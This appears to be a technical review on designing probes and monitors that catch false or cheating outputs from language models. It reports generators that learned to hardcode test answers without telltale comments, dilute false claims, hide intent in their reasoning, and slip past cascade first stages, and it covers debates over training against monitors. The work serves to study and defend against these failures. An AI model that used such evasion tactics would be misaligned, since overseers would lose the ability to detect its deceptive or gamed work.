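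In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the generator evaded a detector by changing its text alone. They had replaced the self-probe in training with a simple detector based on how often each word appeared. In their original data, 93% of hardcoded solutions mentioned the shortcut in a comment. The generator learned to leave out such comments, and by step 240 cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The detector's AUROC on those solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked cheats as less suspicious than honest code. The self-probe still flagged 96% of the cheats.

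A detector based on 22 features of the code's structure and contents held up much better. One feature was how many of the expected answers appeared directly in the program. After the same number of steps, only 1.2% of passing solutions were cheats, probably because a generator can delete a comment without affecting the cheat, whereas a hardcoded program usually has to contain the answers. But features that measured the cheat directly weren't always enough. A detector that used only the seven features about literal answers and inputs let through more cheating, at 10.5% of passing solutions after 120 steps.

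## Building an observer that is harder to fool

An observer is harder to fool if its score depends on features that a false text must contain, such as the literal answers in a hardcoded program. Several design choices help with this, but most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary text or from people trying to beat a monitor by hand. Researchers have tested only a few by training a generator against the resulting observer.

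### Long texts

Averaging over a text lets accurate tokens dilute a false claim, as when twelve accurate tokens hid the invented cost of the bridge repairs. One remedy is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, but it stops working when the text gets very long. Suppose ten tokens contain an attack and each gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those ten carry 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 1% in a prompt of 900,000.

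Another option is to use only the highest-scoring tokens. Harmless text can't dilute the attack then, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores too high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens sets off the monitor about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for their Gemini probe, which averages over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table shows the error rates on prompts of up to about a million tokens:

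| How the probe combines tokens | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on very long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the ten-token average is a much less expensive option. In the bridge example, the highest average over four tokens is about 1.8 if each accurate token scores −2.15, so the monitor would flag the claim no matter how much accurate text followed it.

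*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar probe at Anthropic, which averages scores over 16 tokens during training. Each label covers a whole conversation, although most of a harmful conversation may be harmless. Training therefore gives the most weight to the places where the probe is already most confident of harm, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag a harmless opening. The probe also uses the activations of every layer, and versions that use fewer layers miss more attacks. An outside observer could also use every layer, since it computes them all anyway.

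A plain average may be good enough for short answers. Rathmayr and colleagues got their results with one, but their longest input was under 3,000 tokens, and they compared averaging only with single tokens. An observer that checks long reports would probably need windows.

Better pooling prevents dilution but does little to catch disguised attacks. When Gemini rewrote attacks as stories, the plain average missed 48% of them and the ten-token version missed 42%. In their coding experiments, Wong and colleagues used a probe based on the highest-scoring tokens, and the generator learned to cheat in most runs anyway.

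### Fewer weights to fit

A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training texts, so Rathmayr and colleagues compressed the activations to 512 combinations of numbers. This raised the AUROC on new responses by 0.03 to 0.10 across their four observers. It adds no computation when the probe runs, because the compression is merged into the probe's weights. Using 256 or 1,024 combinations worked about as well.

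Compression might help more under optimization. Some combinations of activations barely vary in ordinary text, so the probe's training data hardly constrain their weights. A generator in training may produce unusual text in which those combinations vary a lot, and their arbitrary weights could then change the score substantially. Compression sets those weights to zero. This is only a plausible argument, because Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary text. Compression could also discard a weak but real signal. That loss seems small on ordinary text, where keeping all the weights and penalizing large ones more heavily did better by at most 0.01.

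### Training examples from the deployment

Rathmayr and colleagues also compared two sets of training data. One had 15,090 responses with human labels and the source passages. The other had up to 428,619 answers to questions, with no source passages and with labels that a program assigned based on overlap with the correct answer. Probes trained on the smaller set had AUROCs 0.16 to 0.24 higher. Part of this gap came from other differences between the probes, and correcting for the largest of these narrowed it to between 0.08 and 0.21.

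Deception probes are just as sensitive to their training data. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted 2,000 self-probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example combined a factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

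A generic pair of instructions gave an AUROC of only 0.374 on a dataset in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers tried many instructions and reported whichever did best on the test data. Probes fitted on examples from the test datasets did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

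Labeled examples from the deployment are probably more useful than a clever generic training set, but they are expensive and go out of date when training changes what the generator writes. In the coding experiments, a probe fitted on cheats from earlier runs suppressed cheating better than one fitted on generic deception. This is some evidence that suitable examples also help when the generator is optimized against the probe.

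### Hard examples

Near misses are especially useful training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, reports that adding synthetic harmless examples generated from a list of permitted topics made a text classifier over 40% more robust to attacks.

Harmless examples help catch harmful ones, probably because training on them lets the developer lower the classifier's threshold. Suppose harmless questions about chemistry score as high as 3, so the developer has to set the threshold at 3 to avoid false alarms. If training on such questions brings their scores down to 1, the developer can lower the threshold to 1, and the classifier then catches every attack that scores between 1 and 3.

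Hard examples can also break a misleading correlation. The toy probe for the bridge summary had a negative weight on copied wording, so the generator could lower the score from 1.5 to −0.5 by copying sentences from the article. Adding false summaries with plenty of copied wording to the training data would push that weight toward zero. If it reached zero and the other weights stayed the same, the padded summary would still score 1.5.

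Someone has to discover a trick before anyone can add examples of it to the training data. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled the short near misses for the Gemini probes, whereas Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker to find failures automatically. Their results are some of the best evidence on how such repairs hold up under optimization, because generators could train for longer on the repaired reward model before quality fell. But fixing one weakness can expose another. Wolf and colleagues' second probe, used on its own, ended the excess of sorting problems but led to exercises that were far too easy.

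### When monitors make the same mistakes

If one monitor misses 20% of false texts, a second might catch some of them. How many depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors coincide exactly, both miss 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, two monitors with the same miss rate m both miss

m² + ρ m (1 − m)

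of the false texts, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.5, that is 12%.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each flags 1% of good texts and a flag from either one counts, together they flag up to 2%. Keeping the total at 1% may require stricter thresholds, which raise the miss rates again.

The same correlation matters when a generator trains against both monitors. Reducing the joint miss rate from 20% to 4% makes undetected lies one fifth as common at the start of training. By the earlier formula, though, a somewhat weaker KL penalty could cancel this benefit.

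Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in this dataset and 7 in another. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even across companies, so two strong observers from different companies may still share many mistakes.

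Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. A grader that makes the same mistake as the generator marks the wrong answer as correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1 and several Claude models. All four models tested got the same 6 of 46 science questions wrong, though this is a very small sample.

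Afrin and Shihab use their variance formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like mistakes the whole panel shares.

Choosing observers from different families may help less than hoped. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors on a code-checking task and found that pairs from different families did no better than equally skilled pairs from the same family.

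In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models under optimization. They trained five T5 models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different T5 models were more robust to optimization than ensembles whose members came from the same one, and both were more robust than a single reward model.

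In one of their tasks, which was similar to the bridge example, a generator had to write summaries that the source article supported, and separate models scored them. The generator learned to write summaries that were too short. Short summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and every model in the ensemble rewarded them. Several probes on the same observer would probably be even less diverse than these reward models, because they would all use the same activations. Natarajan and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between the scores of six probes for supposedly different kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery.

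### Moving one probe between observers

A probe fitted on one model doesn't normally work on another, because the numbers in the two models' activation vectors have different meanings and the vectors may differ in length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a way around this, which could reduce the resources needed to run several observers.

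Their method uses a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors. For each new text, they join the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector u and measure its angle to the corresponding vector v for each anchor:

angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

One model might place a text at 20°, 70° and 85° from three anchors, and another at 25°, 66° and 88°. Both descriptions list the angles to the anchors in the same order, so the same probe can use either. A new model only has to process the anchors once, without any labels.

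The moved probes often worked well. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, probes that predicted the correct answer had an AUROC of 0.96 whether or not they had been moved. Results were worse on BeaverTails, a collection of unsafe requests, where moving the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 among the original models, and to 0.63 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS 20B, two newer models. The last two figures are uncertain because those models rarely gave unsafe answers. A moved probe for correct math solutions also failed on GPT-OSS, with an AUROC of 0.52, although a probe fitted directly on that model reached about 0.79.

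In all these tests, the probes used a model's activations to predict something about its own answer or the question it was answering. Applying these results to observers that check other models' text is an extrapolation.

The saving may also be modest for outside observers. The labels describe the texts, so a developer can reuse the same labeled responses with any observer. Rathmayr and colleagues needed only 14 to 50 minutes to fit a probe for each of their observers. A portable probe would be more useful if the labeled texts were confidential, though the new observer would still need the anchors.

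A more basic problem with building an ensemble from portable probes is that a probe keeps its decision rule when it moves to another model. The move also works only if both models organize the relevant information in a similar way. If the rule overweights copied wording on one observer, it may do the same on the next. Three observers with copies of one probe could therefore share more mistakes than three observers with separately trained probes, though Bakker and Louizos didn't measure this.

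### Combining different kinds of detector

Rathmayr and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining their probe with a different type of detector. LettuceDetect is a text classifier with 396 million parameters that scores each token of a response as supported or unsupported. They averaged its highest token score (weighted 45%) with the probe's probability (weighted 55%).

For example, the toy probe gave the diluted summary about the bridge a probability of only 22%. If the span detector gives "$4 million" a score of 0.9, the combined score is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.22, or about 0.53, just above the flagging threshold of 0.5.

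The AUROCs for the probe on the largest observer were:

| Responses | Span detector | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six generators pooled | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |
| Average over the six generators | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4 only | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |

The two detectors seem to make different mistakes. On summaries, the span detector scored 0.746 and the probe 0.838, but the span detector was slightly better on text written from structured records. The researchers chose the weights for combining the detectors on the test data, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC. With the smallest observer, the combination still reached 0.915.

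The two detectors can run at the same time on separate processors, so using both isn't much slower than using the observer alone. In a trial with two processors, the combination took about a third longer than the slower detector would have taken alone.

However, both detectors learned from the same annotations, so a generator that specialized in the kinds of error the annotators missed might get past both. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the combination only on ordinary text.

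Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with harmful content. Their probe's scores were less correlated with those of a small text classifier than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, and the probe and small classifier together stopped more attacks than the two text classifiers together. Their probe uses the activations of the model it protects, so the pair combines a self-probe with an outside classifier. Given both results, it seems reasonable to look for a different kind of detector before adding another of the same kind.

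### Sending some cases to a stronger checker

Running several detectors on every text can take a lot of compute if one of them is a large model. A cascade runs a less compute-intensive probe first and sends only some texts to the large model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests passed if they scored below the lower threshold and were flagged if they scored above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest.

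When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash overruled correct decisions by the probe.

Rathmayr and colleagues tried sending only the span detector's uncertain cases to the probe and replacing the span detector's scores for those cases with the probe's. This improved the ranking but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.03 to 0.04, because no single threshold suited the resulting mixture of scores. Averaging the two scores for every response worked better.

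Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines the two ideas. A probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of the total. It cost about one fortieth as much as running a large classifier on everything.

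The classifier evaluates each reply together with the user's prompt. Anthropic's previous system checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers found ways to get replies that looked harmless when read without the prompt. An observer that checks summaries needs the source article for much the same reason.

Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over about 1,700 hours and found only one serious weakness. At the previous system's rate, they would have found about four. This is encouraging, but both counts are small, and the questions and the payments to attackers had changed between tests. Experts with automated tools had also broken an earlier version of the cascade. People searching for weaknesses test a monitor harder than ordinary text does, but nobody in these tests trained a generator on the monitor's score.

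Such training could exploit a cascade's first stage, because a false text that the probe confidently passes never reaches the stronger checker. Two of the evasive lies in Cundy and Gleave's museum example scored −2.0 and −7.4. If a cascade sent only texts scoring between −3 and 3 to the stronger checker, it would recheck the first lie but let the second through. A wider range would catch more such lies but give the stronger checker more texts to review. The developer could also send it a random sample of the texts that the probe confidently passed, so that no score would guarantee that a text escaped the second check.

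### Looking up the evidence

None of these designs can give the observer a fact it lacks. Suppose 20% of a generator's false claims involve facts that the observer has never learned and can't infer from the text. For those claims, the observer's activations contain nothing useful, so a probe on them does no better than chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 1% of those claims. Even if it catches all the remaining false claims, the monitor misses nearly 20% overall.

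Suppose the monitor can also search for documents. If the search finds the right document for three quarters of the unfamiliar claims, and the observer uses it correctly 90% of the time, the monitor catches another 13.5% of all false claims. The observer might need the council's published budget to judge the invented repair cost, but could then do so easily.

Such a check would split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one, and have the observer compare the claim with the evidence. This helps when the observer shares a false belief with the generator, provided the observer relies on the retrieved evidence instead of its memory. It also gives a developer outside evidence of a mistake that every observer in an ensemble makes, which the developer couldn't detect from their scores alone.

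A checker can perform poorly even when it has the right source. Rathmayr and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against a source, on the same responses and source passages as their probes. Its AUROC was only 0.66, compared with at least 0.88 for the probes.

Checking claims one at a time also multiplies false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of accurate claims, it flags about 18% of accurate texts that contain 20 claims. Obeso and colleagues used a model with web search for labeling, and its false-alarm rate was 16%. At that rate, nearly every such text would get at least one false flag.

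A developer could reduce both false alarms and cost by looking up only some of the claims. But if the probe chose which ones, a generator that had learned to fool the probe would also avoid the lookups. The developer can avoid this by choosing claims based on how much harm they would do if false.

A generator optimized against such a checker might make more claims that no document can confirm or refute, such as private facts or vague generalizations. It might also keep inventing facts if another part of the reward encourages it, as the reward for detail did in Wong and colleagues' biography task.

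## Using, withholding and testing the monitor

A developer who has built a good monitor must decide whether to use its scores to train the generator. Doing so might make the generator more honest, but once training has rewarded low scores, a low score is weaker evidence of honesty. Wehner and Fritz call this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable when people turn it into a target.

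### Keeping the monitor out of training

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers can train on a model's final output, but should never train on a technique that analyzes how the model produced it. He called such training "the most forbidden technique" because it teaches the model to defeat the analysis, and developers can then no longer tell when the model misbehaves. Byrnes (2026) quotes this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with it for language models.

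The reason for this rule also applies to training on an outside observer's score. If a developer trains the generator on the only good monitor available, they have no independent way to check the result. The rule's literal wording might still allow such training, because the observer processes only the final output.

Byrnes makes an exception for systems in which the reward can't directly change whatever the monitor examines. A system that monitors an observer with frozen weights seems to qualify. But Byrnes adds that if the system happens to produce a deceptive plan that the monitor doesn't flag, the reward will make such plans more common. Cundy and Gleave's generator probably learned to lie in a similar way.

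OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) also supports keeping monitors out of training. Penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning didn't stop most of its misbehavior, and the model learned to hide its intent. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the dispute, cites Josh Levy's objection that the monitor checked the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the easiest response was to keep cheating and stop mentioning it. A generator can't hide a false claim this way from a monitor that checks the finished text, because the claim has to appear there.

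MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that developers can act on a monitor's result without training on it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. In a test, 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass, but a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer penalizes failure during training, training will probably make that change to the misaligned models, and a model that passes will still be about 10% likely to be aligned.

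If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the test keeps its value. If 1,000 ideas produce 100 aligned models and 900 misaligned ones, and 90 of each pass, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concedes that this helps little if good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, that chance is about 2%.

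The 10% figure depends on the assumption that evading the test is easier than becoming aligned. This assumption is reasonable but not always true, as the honest generators in several experiments show.

### Letting it in under conditions

Cundy and Gleave think developers will probably adopt something like their method anyway because it saves money on expert reviewers. They recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant kind of text, a training method that doesn't learn from the generator's own attempts, and a strong KL penalty toward an honest reference model. They also recommend a held-out monitor to check whether the generator has adapted to the one used in training.

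These conditions may be hard to meet. Cundy and Gleave note that methods which learn from the generator's own attempts usually perform better, and that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller KL penalties. A developer competing on performance would have to give up some of it to meet the conditions.

Nanda (2026) argues more generally, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that all training rewards some stand-in for good behavior, so there is no principled reason to allow rewards based on outputs but forbid rewards based on internals. Training also tends to take the easiest route to a reward, so if honesty is easy to learn, fooling the monitor only has to be harder than being honest. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a monitor's misses did little harm unless an undetected lie earned a bonus.

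Using several kinds of monitor may block the easy ways to evade detection. The survey describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden security holes in code. When a monitor checked only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler holes. When a monitor checked the reasoning too, the model used the reasoning to argue that the code was harmless. When the model was trained against both monitors together, it could no longer use its reasoning to do better without setting off the monitor that checked both.

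The survey quotes a reply to Nanda from Bronson Schoen, who thinks the important thing is to have a held-out detector. Schoen worries that companies will assume a training method is safe until somebody proves that it teaches models to hide things. Nanda answers that there are many kinds of detector, so breaking one may leave others working, and that outside researchers could easily test for this kind of hiding.

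The two sides' positions are fairly close in practice. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that the main problem is training on every reliable method at once, and the survey suggests training on some monitors and saving others for evaluation. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) adds that training methods may differ greatly in how much misbehavior they remove relative to how much they damage monitoring.

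It is still unclear how much the withheld monitors differ from those used in training. Leaving a monitor out of training isn't enough to make it independent, and in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the judges held out of training lost accuracy too.

### How selection uses up a held-out score

Using a held-out monitor to reject generators also favors generators that evade it, although usually much less than training against it would. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a generator that gets past the held-out monitor. A developer who does 20 independent runs and keeps the generator with the lowest score will end up with such a generator at most 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, and can make a generator frequently use a phrase that it initially produced one time in a million.

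This limit no longer holds once the developer uses the scores to decide what to try next. MacDermott admits that developers normally do this and can overfit to a validation score, though in practice the problem is much smaller than with training.

Repeated failures also lower the chance that a model that eventually passes is aligned. A commenter on MacDermott's post points out that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. Suppose that either 19% or 1% of ideas work, with equal probability, so the average is still 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail before one passes, the chance is only about 25%, because the failures suggest that alignment is hard. A developer who reports only the final pass omits this evidence.

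Luck can also make the best-scoring generator look better than it is. If 20 generators all have a true flag rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 texts, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 3.7%. Testing that generator on new texts would correct this error. But if the generator has a style the monitor tends to miss, the same monitor would miss it again. Detecting that requires another monitor, preferably one that wasn't used in any earlier choice.

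### Access, thresholds and retraining

A monitor's scores can influence training through the people who see them. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labelers an alarm connected to a probe is equivalent to their method, even if nobody intends to train on the probe. A developer who wants to keep a monitor out of training therefore has to hide its scores from the people who rate answers or choose training settings.

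A middle course is to use the monitor's flags to find out what went wrong. The survey lists repairing the task that made the cheating possible among its alternatives to penalties. In Wong and colleagues' biography experiment, removing the extra reward for detail improved accuracy more than monitoring did. Using flags this way still makes the monitor somewhat less independent, but it doesn't reward the generator for a low score.

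The monitor's effectiveness also depends on what the system does after a flag. If the system discards each flagged draft and asks for another, a false draft may eventually pass. For example, if the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each false draft, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Sending repeated failures to a person would be safer than asking for new drafts until one passes.

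Setting a strict threshold takes more data than one might expect. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for the number n of independent acceptable texts that a developer needs in order to be 95% confident of keeping the FPR below α:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among those n texts, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that chance to 5% or less requires 59 texts for an α of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Cundy and Gleave had only about 300 examples for setting thresholds, and concluded that they would need thousands to tell the strictest settings apart.

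A threshold set on enough data may still give too many false alarms if that data differs from the cases the monitor later sees. Gao tested probes that used an AI agent's activations to predict whether it would obey a malicious instruction it had just received, hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20% on the test cases. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference, so the test cases must have differed from the ones used to set the thresholds. At the threshold meant to give at most 5% false alarms, one probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 unsafe cases.

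Lowering the threshold makes sense when new false texts still score above most true ones, as they did with Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive generator. Their DPO generator was harder to deal with because its answers had raised scores although 85% of them were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many truthful answers. If fresh labels show that false and true texts now score about the same, moving the threshold can't help, and the developer has to refit the probe or change the observer.

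Refitting is safest when the new probe is used only to check the generator, not to train it. Nanda worries more about refitting a probe every 100 steps during training than about training against a fixed one, because the generator may learn internal representations that no probe can use. A generator can't change an outside observer's representations this way. But if each new probe becomes the next training target, the generator might learn to fool one after another, until its remaining falsehoods are ones the observer's activations barely separate from true text. Nobody seems to have tested this with an outside observer.

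To detect drift, a developer can periodically rescore a fixed set of texts. A frozen observer should give them the same scores each time, so any change suggests that the software is the cause. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 sentiment and spam probes on three models, varying the numerical precision and the number of texts processed together. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the text was identical. Rathmayr and colleagues lost far more accuracy when they mixed precisions, so Khatri's figure may not hold for a different setup.

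Verdicts changed only for texts very close to the threshold. A generator trained on a pass-or-fail score gains little by scoring much below the threshold, so its texts might cluster just under it and change verdict more often. The developer should therefore look at the whole distribution of scores on new output. A new cluster just under the threshold is a reason to check those texts by hand.

### What the flag rate can't show

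Suppose a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% checks 100,000 texts, of which 1% are bad. It flags 800 bad texts and 990 good ones, so about 45% of its flags are correct. The table compares this with two possible results of training the generator:

| | Before training | Generator evades | Generator improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad texts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 367 |
| TPR | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Bad texts flagged | 800 | 300 | 294 |
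| Good texts flagged | 990 | 990 | 996 |
| All flags | 1,790 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Flags that are correct | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Bad texts missed | 200 | 700 | 73 |

The number of flags falls by 28% in both cases. Checking every flagged text wouldn't distinguish them either, because the share of correct flags is also the same. The two cases differ almost entirely in the texts that the monitor passed.

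The developer therefore has to label a random sample of unflagged texts without using the monitor. In a sample of 1,000, about 7 texts would be bad if the generator is evading the monitor, and probably 0 or 1 if the generator has improved. A sample of 300 would be risky, since it would contain no bad texts about 12% of the time even if the generator is evading the monitor.

The labels also have to be very accurate. If a checker wrongly marks 1% of good texts as bad, the sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 mistakes, and the comparison becomes roughly 17 against 11. Checking every text marked as bad a second time would remove most of these errors with little extra work. The checker needs evidence that the monitor lacks, such as the council's actual budget for the bridge, because otherwise the checker may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

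Lowering the threshold can recover the missed texts, but it also flags more good ones. If it restores the TPR to 80% and raises the FPR to 5%, the monitor flags 800 bad texts and 4,950 good ones, and only 14% of the flags are correct.

The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent steps. A developer who measures false alarms for single replies but sends whole conversations to reviewers could badly underestimate the reviewers' work. Averages can also hide differences between kinds of text. With a text-based monitor that Gao used for comparison, both false alarms at the 5% setting came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The rate was 14% for those tasks and under 3% overall, though two false alarms are too few to establish a pattern.

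### What a robustness test has to report

A claim that a monitor resists evasion means little unless the testers report how hard they pushed the generator to evade it. They should say whether they used prompting, repeated drafts or training, how many texts the generator wrote, and how far it moved from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, they should also give the KL penalty and every part of the reward, including any reward an undetected falsehood could receive. A generator that stayed honest because lying brought no extra reward hasn't tested the monitor very hard. Including an attacker that is rewarded only for false texts that pass the monitor would help, since Bukharin and colleagues' attacker found far more weaknesses than ordinary training did.

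Testers should separately describe what the attacker had access to. They should say whether the generator received the exact score or learned only whether each text passed, which gives it less information. They should also say whether the attacker had the probe's training data or another copy of the observer, and how many times it could query the monitor.

The ground truth has to come from documents, hidden tests or experts, not from the monitor. A model that labeled the probe's training examples shouldn't also grade the final result. The grading instructions should also cover misleading omissions, which the judge in Cundy and Gleave's experiment often missed.

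The testers should then run the same new texts through the original monitor at its old threshold, the original probe at a better threshold, a newly fitted probe, and at least one held-out monitor. They must fit the new probe on some of the texts and test it on others. The results show whether the falsehoods get past only the old threshold, a newly fitted probe as well, or even the held-out monitors. The testers should also report whether anyone used the held-out scores to choose between generators.

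Saving the texts themselves is important because two laboratories that each generate new text could disagree even if they use the same monitor. In Khatri's experiments, 12.9% of verdicts changed when small computing differences had led a model to generate different words. Khatri recommends stating the computing setup and reporting how many individual verdicts change, because total accuracy hides changes that cancel out.

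Testers should set their thresholds and sample sizes before seeing the results. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases in the agent test and ended up with 38. Instead of adding two more, Gao labeled the test as having insufficient support.

Finally, if the monitor catches all 300 independent false texts in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. Three hundred rewordings of the same lie would provide much less evidence. Zhou and Tao's runs against the same monitor ended very differently, so 300 texts from one trained generator don't show what another training run would produce. Even if ten independent runs all end without evasion, the true share of runs that produce it could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.
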